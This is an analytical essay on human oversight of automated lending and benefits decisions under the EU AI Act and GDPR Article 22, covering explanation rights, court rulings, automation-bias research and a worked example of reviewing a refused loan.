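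An overseer who watches only the totals will not notice if the model wrongly refuses 30 people every month because of a namesake's missed payments. Thirty refusals are within the normal variation, and because the error recurs each month, it causes no sudden jump. An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each refusal might find some of them. Individual review is better than supervision at catching errors peculiar to one person's file, but worse at catching faults that affect many people in the same way.

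Timing is another limit, which Baum and Laux acknowledge. An overseer who reads the logs every Friday can correct the model for the following week, but that correction doesn't help someone refused on Monday. The overseer could still reverse the refusal, but only supervision before it took effect could have prevented it.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair because it sets good supervision against bad individual review. Baum and Laux limit their claim to Article 22's wording, but in practice regulators and courts already reject token involvement, as Uber found when it could not show what its team in Kraków had done. A fairer comparison would be between effective supervision and meaningful involvement in each case. Baum and Laux's argument is conceptual, and they do not measure which of these prevents more wrong refusals.

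Nor does supervision release the lender from Article 22, since a refusal that nobody examined is still solely automated.

Baum and Laux's advice about staffing is useful either way. An analyst who confirms refusals all day may find it hard to judge the model critically, because the analyst is part of the same process. Baum and Laux suggest having someone more independent review the overall patterns, and designing the software to show where the analyst's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. For the review, the lender could give the totals to an employee in its risk department who handles no applications.

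### Enabling oversight without ensuring it

Article 14 does not ensure that overseers do their job. It requires the provider to deliver a system that people "are enabled" to oversee. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16, which makes providers responsible for their systems' compliance with this requirement. A provider that supplies a clear dashboard, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button may therefore comply even if a lender's staff never open the dashboard.

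Article 26 covers the lender's obligations. A vendor cannot choose the lender's staff or give them authority, so it makes sense for the vendor to supply the tools and the lender to supply competent people. The lender must also monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes dangerous.

This answers only part of the objection, because competence, training and authority make good oversight possible but do not show that it happens. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that regulators can observe whether a company assigned and trained somebody, but not whether that person could catch a fault. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly concludes that there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers understand a system's limitations well enough.

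Bauer thinks a provider can prove such a capability only by promising to pay if things go wrong, because a company that doubted its own staff would hesitate to make that promise. But he considers it an open question how large a promise courts would enforce.

A more direct approach is to test whether people can "effectively" oversee the system, as Article 14(1) requires. A vendor could plant faults in a test version and see whether trained users find them. If nine in ten users miss a fault that the dashboard was supposed to reveal, the vendor would struggle to argue that people can effectively oversee the system. The Act doesn't expressly require this test, but a regulator could reasonably ask for the results. A lender could run the same test on its own overseers.

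### Dates, guidelines and standards

The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The main start date had been 2 August 2026. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

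If a system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The lender could put its model into service in November 2027 and have no duties under Articles 14 and 26 until it significantly redesigns the model, while a competitor that starts in January 2028 has them from the first day. It may be unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, because the amendment expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from special rules on data for detecting bias and for supervised testing.

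The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Its guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In the meantime, Spain's AI authority, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14.

Official guidance on the overlap with the GDPR is also still pending. In a January 2026 joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS confirmed that the EDPB was preparing guidelines on this with the Commission. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. No draft seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines could usefully clarify whether one employee may be both the overseer under the AI Act and the reviewer under the GDPR, and what to do when those roles conflict.

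Technical standards are further along. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review. Including retrospective review fits the reading that Article 14 allows correction after a decision. The draft also has clauses on how quickly a human must react, on overload and on testing for automation bias, so it may supply some of the tests that the Act lacks. An international draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight of AI systems in general.

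Once the Commission has published a reference to a European standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well. In that case, they will address comments from the consultation only in the next version. If critics pointed out in September 2026 that the oversight standard's test for automation bias was too easy, providers might still use that test for the first systems the Act covers.

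## Explanation, human review and challenge after a decision

The person who supervises a lender's model may never look at a particular refusal, so a refused applicant needs rights of her own. The GDPR gives her the right to be told that software made the decision, to have it explained, to have a person intervene, and to contest the result.

The later rights depend on the earlier ones. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her application has little reason to ask for a human review, because she will probably assume that an employee has already read her file. Without an explanation, she can ask for a review but can only say that she disagrees. Once she learns that the software used a monthly income of €1,500, she can send payslips that show €2,400, but they help only if the reviewer can change the result.

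PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) describes a similar case in social housing, documented by the Dutch data protection authority. Software excluded a man named Jason from viewings because it miscalculated his income. He discovered this only by requesting his data.

The four rights also differ in scope. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to tell people, without being asked, about automated decisions under Article 22 and the logic involved. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information. The GDPR guarantees human intervention and a challenge only under the contract and consent exceptions. A benefits claimant whose automated decision rests on a statute can therefore normally get an explanation under the GDPR, but any right to a review has to come from the statute. The Dutch authority wrote in a letter about the tax administration,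 published in the government's Officiële bekendmakingen (official publications), that automated decisions must always be knowable, transparent and explainable to the person concerned.

### Did the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained, because the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is not binding. The safeguards listed in Article 22(3) do not include an explanation.

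Sceptics of a right to explanation pointed out that an earlier draft of the GDPR had included one and that legislators seemed to have dropped it on purpose. In their view, "meaningful information about the logic involved" meant a general description of the system. Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase for information that a company usually gives before it has an individual decision to explain. On this reading, a lender need only tell all its applicants that it considers income and payment history.

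The other side replied that a right to contest a decision is worth little to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. A person can also use Article 15 after the decision, when the company has a result to explain. Metikoš (2023) expected the Amsterdam rulings for the Uber and Ola drivers to have major consequences for this dispute, in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time").

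### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

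The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new. CK sued again. The information she had received also seemed wrong, because it showed very good credit standing while the operator had refused her for poor credit.

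The CJEU held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The court reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The ruling went against those who doubted that this right existed. The court did not have to treat recital 71 as binding, because it found the right in Article 15 and used the recital to interpret it.

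The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a form the person can easily understand, and make clear which of their data the software used. Because it must cover what was actually applied, the agency must explain the difference if it gave the operator one assessment of CK and showed her another.

Neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value that each factor contributed and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers. A statistician might have been able to detect a false account from the formula and the list, but most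 people could not use them, and a lender's source code would not explain a refusal to an applicant either.

A company can fake an intelligible explanation more easily than a complete one. CK can check her own data, because the right of access includes them, but she has to trust the company's account of how it used them unless an authority or a court verifies it. This is a real weakness, because her complaint was partly that the company's account contradicted the facts.

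The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A lender could give such a counterfactual explanation by telling an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been €400 higher. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a man in Finland learned from such an explanation that he would have received a loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He learned this only because the explanation covered sex and language. If a lender mentions only income, the applicant will not find out that her postcode also counted against her. *Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, criticises the court for leaving open what counts as meaningful, and looks to computer science and American standards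 bodies for guidelines.

### Who decides what stays secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot use such a rule to settle conflicts between access and secrecy in advance. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The person may not get a full explanation, but the company cannot refuse all information on grounds of secrecy.

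This stops a lender from ending the matter simply by claiming a trade secret, but the applicant may have to wait for an authority or a court before she can contest the decision. The CJEU answered more than five years after the first Austrian court had ruled for CK. Other cases have since moved faster. For example, Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

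German courts continued to disagree in 2025. In one ruling in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online legal collection, a court required an agency to explain which data affected a score and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason not to. In another ruling, also in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a court found no automated decision under Article 22 and therefore no duty to explain. It also accepted the trade secrecy argument.

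OQ's complaint led to the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, and her case then returned to Wiesbaden. On 19 November 2025, the administrative court there found SCHUFA's general description of its method inadequate. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, OQ had applied for €5,000 from TeamBank in July 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although the agency had no record of missed payments.

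SCHUFA must identify the data it used for OQ, explain why they help to predict repayment, and rank them by their influence on her score. It must also explain how changes in the data would alter the score, whether her neighbourhood affected it, and why 85.96%, which most people would take for a good mark, meant high risk. SCHUFA may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, likewise stresses in a summary that the explanation must be specific to the individual rather than abstract.

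The court was sceptical about secrecy partly because SCHUFA had announced a new score in April 2025 that replaced more than 250 possible factors with twelve published criteria. This doesn't quite follow, because a company can publish a new method and still have reasons to protect an old one. The court argued more persuasively that a company can tell a person why she scored badly without showing her the formula.

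OQ had sued Hesse's data protection authority, so the court ordered the authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority choose the measures. The court also allowed an appeal.

### The Dutch draft guidance

On 21 April 2026, the Dutch authority published a 31-page draft with instructions for applying the CJEU's standard. The authority took comments until 26 May and planned to publish the final guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's conference announcement, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

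The draft requires two explanations. Organisations must provide a general one without being asked, usually in a privacy statement, covering the kinds of data they may use and how much weight the data carry overall. They must also explain an individual decision on request. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), this second explanation covers the personal data that influenced the decision, the main elements of the algorithm, including weights and intermediate scores, and how the data led to the result. The organisation normally has one month to answer, and up to two more in complex cases.

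The draft's example of a bad explanation tells a loan applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". A better version states that the lender refused the loan and that the amount requested had the most influence. Even this would not satisfy the draft's own list, because it leaves out the other data and their weights, but it could serve as the short overview that the authority recommends, with further detail behind a link. The authority also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear.

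The draft's implications for the choice of model are more demanding. PPC Land describes a spectrum that starts with simple models, such as a formula that prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, where anyone can see how an extra square metre changes the price. For more complex models, a company can use software that estimates how much each factor contributed to a result, or it can give counterfactuals. The authority warns that these techniques may need to be supplemented with additional information, citing research that found none of them complete enough to let a person check a decision. This is more cautious than the CJEU, which suggested that a counterfactual might suffice.

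Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) reports that the authority believes nobody can currently explain the decisions of the most opaque models, such as large neural networks, adequately. It therefore considers organisations that use them unlikely to meet their duties. If the final guidance keeps this view, a Dutch lender would have to rule out such a model for solely automated refusals before building it, however accurate its predictions. Asking a language model to justify its own output would not help either. The authority reasons that a model which answers "3" for the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9 has described the answer without explaining how the system produced it.

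### A second right under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. *Den registreredes rettigheder ved fuldautomatiserede afgørelser efter GDPR artikel 22* (Sønderborg and Bredkjær, 2026), a Danish law thesis, examines this right alongside Article 22 of the GDPR. A person can use the right if a deployer has based a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She must claim against the deployer, not the vendor. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, except critical infrastructure. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

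Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even if a human made the decision. If an analyst at the lender properly examines an application and refuses it partly because of the model's score, the applicant can ask how the score contributed to the refusal, but Article 86 gives her no right to a second review. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so after a solely automated refusal she would rely on the GDPR.

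Another gap may arise when a bank buys credit scores from an agency, because Article 86 covers decisions "taken by the deployer". If the agency is the deployer but the bank refuses the loan, each can argue that the article doesn't apply to it. A court could close this gap by treating the score itself as a decision, as the CJEU did in 2023. The Act's high-risk rules start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

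The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also entitles consumers to an explanation and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human takes part. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. A proposed Dutch rule for financial firms would also require a "clear and comprehensible explanation". According to official advice in Officiële bekendmakingen, its substance is the same as the GDPR's.

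### One refused loan from start to finish

A nurse asks the hypothetical lender for a €10,000 loan. She earns €1,500 a month at a hospital and €900 at a care home, but the software that reads her bank statements recognises only the hospital as an employer. The model gives her 412 points, below the threshold of 450, and the software refuses her within a minute under the contract exception.

A poor explanation would tell her that her score was too low and that the lender's model may consider income, payment history and other factors. This would be true of every refused applicant, so she could not tell from it that anything had gone wrong.

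To explain the decision adequately, the lender would need to tell her that software made it and no employee examined it. She scored 412 and needed 450. The most important factor was her monthly income, which the lender put at €1,500 from her bank statements, followed by a phone bill that she paid 40 days late in March. With an income of €2,600 and no other changes, she would have reached 450. In the letter, the lender would also tell her how to request a review, send documents and complain to the supervisory authority.

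She replies that her income is €2,400 and attaches payslips from both employers. She adds that the phone bill was late because the company kept sending it to her old address, and encloses the company's apology.

The lender should correct the income figure, since the GDPR gives the applicant a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected. With an income of €2,400, the model gives her 443 points, which is still seven fewer than she needs. An employee who only corrected the figure and reran the model would therefore refuse her again.

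Under the 2017 European guidelines, the reviewer must also take into account anything the person has added. Legal AIR's *How much disclosure and accuracy should be given when explaining a model?* reports the Dutch authority's early view that the reviewer must also give their own assessment.

The reviewer therefore checks whether the care home job is permanent and finds that she has had it for two years. The late payment did happen, but it is weak evidence of her willingness to pay, and the model has no input for why it was late. After rent of €800 and a repayment of €215, she has €1,385 a month left. She would have had €485 left on the income the software used. The reviewer approves the loan and writes down why: the income was wrong, the late bill was the phone company's fault, and she can afford the repayments even though her score is slightly below the threshold.

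A refusal could also have been fair, for example if the care home contract ended in January, but the letter would have had to address the payslips and the phone bill. Article 22 does not expressly require reasons for the outcome of a review, but without reasons neither the nurse nor an authority could tell whether anyone had considered what she sent.

### Does rerunning the model count as a review?

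Rerunning a model on the same data normally produces the same score, so it doesn't test the decision. Rerunning it on corrected data is useful and may be all an applicant wants. If the nurse's score had reached 455, few people would object to the lender approving her immediately.

If the second run produces another refusal, however, and the employee only passes it on, the lender has made a second solely automated decision. The nurse could demand human intervention against that one too, but if the lender kept rerunning the model, no person would ever judge her case. A rerun also cannot take account of her point of view, since the model cannot weigh a letter of apology. A reviewer can reasonably start with a new score but should not rely on it alone.

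### Rights that few people use

All this helps only people who ask, and many don't know they can. The Dutch authority commissioned a survey in April 2025 and published it a year later. Of the 1,480 people who completed it, 37% did not know of their right to human intervention, compared with only 11% who did not know they could ask what an organisation does with their data. Another 37% believed in a right "not to be treated by a computer", which the researchers had made up. The true level of ignorance is probably higher, because the respondents came from an online citizens' panel and only 15% of those invited finished the questionnaire.

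According to PPC Land, 19% of respondents had experienced an adverse decision that an organisation could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 39% did not complain and 5% (about 14 people) contacted the authority. Many of those who did not complain did not know that they could, or where to do so. The question did not separate automated from human decisions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often people use Article 22. *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the authority received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about all kinds of privacy violations in 2025, 75% more than in 2024.

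A serious objection to relying on review after the decision is that few people ask for it. If the lender's software misses a second income in 100 refusals a month and one applicant in twenty asks for a review, the lender reviews five of those refusals. It can help the other 95 only if it treats the nurse's case as a sign of a fault and searches its refusals for applicants with two employers.

Defenders of the GDPR can reply that its most important duties apply even when nobody makes a request. The lender needs an exception before it automates refusals, and it must tell all applicants that it automates them. The fine against Uber, for example, also concerned drivers who did not know about Article 22.

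This reply is convincing about what the law requires, but less so about what happens in practice. Even duties that apply without anyone invoking them need an authority to enforce them, and PPC Land cites EDPB statistics in which only 0.03% of Dutch cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Authorities also learn about violations largely from people who ask questions, and CK, OQ and Jason all began by asking for information about themselves.

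The lender could avoid much of the problem by sending the specific explanation with every refusal. The nurse would then have seen the wrong income figure without having to know that she could ask. The Dutch draft requires the explanation only on request, but software that can produce it for one applicant can also produce it for 3,000.

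## How well human reviewers catch errors

The nurse got her loan because a reviewer read her payslips and was willing to disagree with the software. Much of the protection described so far works only if reviewers do this regularly. Researchers have tested whether people do, usually by giving them partly wrong advice from a model and recording how often they follow it.

Reviewers can rely too much or too little on a system's output. Relying too much, known as automation bias, includes discounting information that contradicts the output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An analyst with this bias would look at the nurse's score of 412, skim her payslips and confirm the refusal. Reviewers with algorithm aversion reject a model's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

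Reviewers may follow a machine's advice when it fits their prejudices, a pattern that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called selective adherence in a 2023 article on public-sector decisions. An analyst who distrusts young men, for example, might accept a 22-year-old man's low score without checking it, but look for reasons to excuse the same score in a 50-year-old woman.

A lender needs to know whether its analysts rely on the model too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Telling them not to trust the model too much could reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

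### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that these policies assume people can do this effectively, and that the evidence shows they mostly cannot. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, letting an agency defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

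Green's description of the policies was fairer in 2021 than it is now. European and British regulators have since specified the authority, competence and information a reviewer needs, and the AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. But an organisation can meet these conditions for good review without ever measuring whether its reviewers catch errors, so his criticism still holds on that point.

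Whether people really are unable to oversee algorithms is harder to judge, because the experiments point in different directions.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. The report also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short case histories. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

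Automation bias may be weaker among people who are doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them problems they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work.

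The Mechanical Turk results probably exaggerate the problem for loan analysts, because crowdworkers who earn more by finishing sooner have an incentive to accept the machine's answer. But an analyst with a daily target has a similar incentive, and wrong suggestions misled the radiologists even though they were experts doing a familiar task.

### 1,411 professionals and a biased model

The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. In summer 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, as reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

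The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". They added up numbers for five minutes, to simulate work, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back, to simulate a loan. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

In one group, 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

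The professionals mostly ignored the model's advice. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

But the biased model still affected the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic, biased model. Despite the warning, participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the biased one. A model can therefore introduce discrimination even if reviewers often disagree with it, because small influences add up over many decisions.

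The evidence on selective adherence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their study followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. However, the professionals' preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without a model, so the model seems to have neither amplified nor reduced their prejudices.

The experiment could not test whether reviewers catch errors by using information the model lacks, which is one of the main reasons for having them. The researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the model the same information about each applicant, so nobody could telephone a care home or read a payslip. The nurse's reviewer was useful because the nurse had sent documents that the model had never processed.

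In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers are too few to generalise from, but the attitude is plausible and would limit what a lender's analysts do about a profitable but unfair model.

### Is a human with a model better than the model alone?

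A reviewer who is sometimes misled by a model's wrong advice may still improve the results overall. To test this, researchers have to compare the person alone, the model alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that made this comparison and were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small. It was 0.27 in tasks where participants chose between fixed options, as a loan analyst does.

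The average includes both gains and losses. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. The AI was also 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, but people were only 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

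This result supports Green in the lender's case. A company usually adopts a scoring model because the model predicts repayment better than its staff do, and human review tends to lower accuracy in that situation. But the comparison again favours the model if reviewers have no facts beyond those the model has. An analyst who is worse than the model at weighing income against payment history may still be better at finding out that the income figure is wrong.

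### What researchers have found since 2025

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. The finding about effort supports the earlier concern about lenders that make a refusal easier to confirm than to reverse.

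*Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI system's answers, found that it is hard to give them useful help when they know the system is usually but not always right. This difficulty matters more as models improve. People find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI systems become more advanced, according to *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind.

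The most encouraging result comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether the participant had been right. Only ten of the papers included feedback on outcomes.

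When participants got feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. Without feedback, they did worse by 0.17. When the AI also explained its advice, the gain with feedback was 0.30 and the loss without it was 0.31. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative because no experiment had varied the feedback and the studies differed in other ways. Still, Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms may partly reflect experiments in which participants had no chance to learn from feedback.

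Loan analysts work in similar conditions. If an analyst approves a loan, it may take years to learn whether the borrower repays. If the analyst confirms a refusal, the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Clerks in Poland, caseworkers in the Netherlands

Public employees have often lacked the time or the permission to disagree with an automated decision, while participants in experiments have both. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on data such as age, education and work history. The profile determined how much help a person received, and clerks could change it but rarely did.

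The EDPS attributes this to excessive workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override the software. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A clerk might have met the jobseeker and known that the profile was wrong, but changing it meant extra work and a possible argument with the manager.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. It used a risk model to select applications for checks, and employees examined the selected cases by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these employees received no information about why the model had scored a case as high risk.

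A caseworker who was not given the reasons for a score could not check them. Nationality was one of the model's factors, and a caseworker who had known this could have discounted a score that was high mainly because a parent was not Dutch. Seeing only the high score, a caseworker would naturally assume there was something to find.

Human review failed for a third reason in Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and produced debt notices, which employees were supposed to review. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review because managers set targets for the number of notices, not for their accuracy.

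These cases support Green's pessimism about oversight as governments have practised it. They are weaker evidence about what reviewers could do, because in each case the organisation withheld something reviewers obviously needed, whether permission to disagree, information or time. The cases are also known because they failed, since a job centre where clerks quietly corrected the software's mistakes would not have become a scandal.

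### Does a reviewer excuse a flawed system?

Green's conclusion that oversight policies legitimise bad systems and shift blame is the least tested part of his argument. Proving it would require evidence that an agency would have dropped or repaired its algorithm if it had not been able to point to a human reviewer. Poland and Australia, for example, might have used their algorithms anyway.

Companies still have an incentive to add a human reviewer in name only. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, and points out that adding a person can take a decision outside some of the GDPR's protections. The crudest form of this is not legally enough, because token involvement does not count, and Uber had to prove what its risk team had done. But few people can afford to take a company to court to find out whether its human review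 was more than token.

Blame shifts to reviewers more visibly inside an organisation than in law. A lender remains responsible for its refusals as the controller, whichever analyst confirmed them. But the analyst may face consequences for approving a borrower who then defaults, whereas nobody is likely to complain about a refusal that followed the model. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people who absorb the blame for a system's failure. An analyst who understands this risk will follow the model more often, even when the applicant's payslips contradict it.

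### 120 errors removed, 135 added

Even analysts who readily overrule the model can increase the lender's errors. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 refusals in a month are wrong because the applicants would have repaid. The analysts review every refusal and reverse 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 120 errors. But they also reverse 5% of the 2,700 correct refusals, which adds 135 errors and brings the total to 315.

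The analysts overturn only 5% of correct refusals, but their mistakes still outnumber their corrections because there are nine correct refusals for every wrong one. To break even, they would have to overturn no more than about 4.4%.

The result also depends on how good the model is, even if the analysts' own performance stays the same:

| Wrong refusals before review | Errors removed (40%) | Errors added (5% of correct refusals) | Errors after review |
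|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 360 | 105 | 645 |
| 300 | 120 | 135 | 315 |
| 60 | 24 | 147 | 183 |

The analysts clearly help when the model is poor, but they triple the number of errors when it is very good. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern. Wilson and colleagues infer from it that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow. In the example, the lender with the best model still makes the fewest errors after review, though it would have made even fewer without the analysts.

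Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the number of errors. A wrong refusal denies someone a loan they could have repaid, while a wrong approval costs the lender money and leaves the borrower with a debt they cannot afford. If the lender earns €800 on a good loan and loses €4,000 on a bad one, the 120 corrections bring in €96,000 and the 135 mistakes cost €540,000.

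The same numbers could justify the review in a benefits office. A wrong refusal might leave a family unable to pay the rent, while a wrong payment might cost the state a few hundred euros, some of it recoverable. Most people would accept 135 wrong payments to prevent 120 wrong refusals.

It also matters who the 120 and the 135 are, although this does not change the total of 315. If most of the corrected refusals concern people with two employers, the review removes a disadvantage the model creates for one group. If most of the mistaken approvals go to applicants who resemble the analysts, the review adds a new form of favouritism.

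Corrections can also reveal a fault in the software, such as the missed second incomes. If fixing the fault prevents 100 wrong refusals a month, then within days it will have prevented more errors than the 15 that the review added.

The lender could also review only the refusals that applicants contest. Suppose 150 refused applicants ask for a review and 60 of them were wrongly refused. That share is much higher than among all refusals because people who know that a figure is wrong are more likely to object. At the same rates, the analysts would correct 24 errors and introduce four or five new ones. Applicants who object also send documents, which should raise the share of errors corrected above 40%. But the other 240 wrongly refused applicants would get no review.

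All these calculations depend on the lender knowing its analysts' error rates. It normally doesn't, because refused applicants can't show whether they would have repaid. Researchers and regulators therefore mostly propose ways to find out what reviewers do, or to make it easier for them to review well.

### Testing the reviewers

The EDPS recommends inserting simulated errors into a reviewer's normal work, following the example of airport security. There, software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert even when real threats are extremely rare, and gives them the feedback that most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis lacked.

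EU institutions can use the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) to assess their own practice. The checklist includes regularly giving reviewers test anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. The tests must not harm the reviewers' work or any real person.

The method works better for luggage screening than for loan review, because an image either contains a gun or does not, while experienced analysts may disagree about whether an applicant should get €10,000. The lender would need test files with a clear answer, such as the nurse's file, which is missing a second income. Such files show whether analysts find factual errors, but show less about how well they judge close cases.

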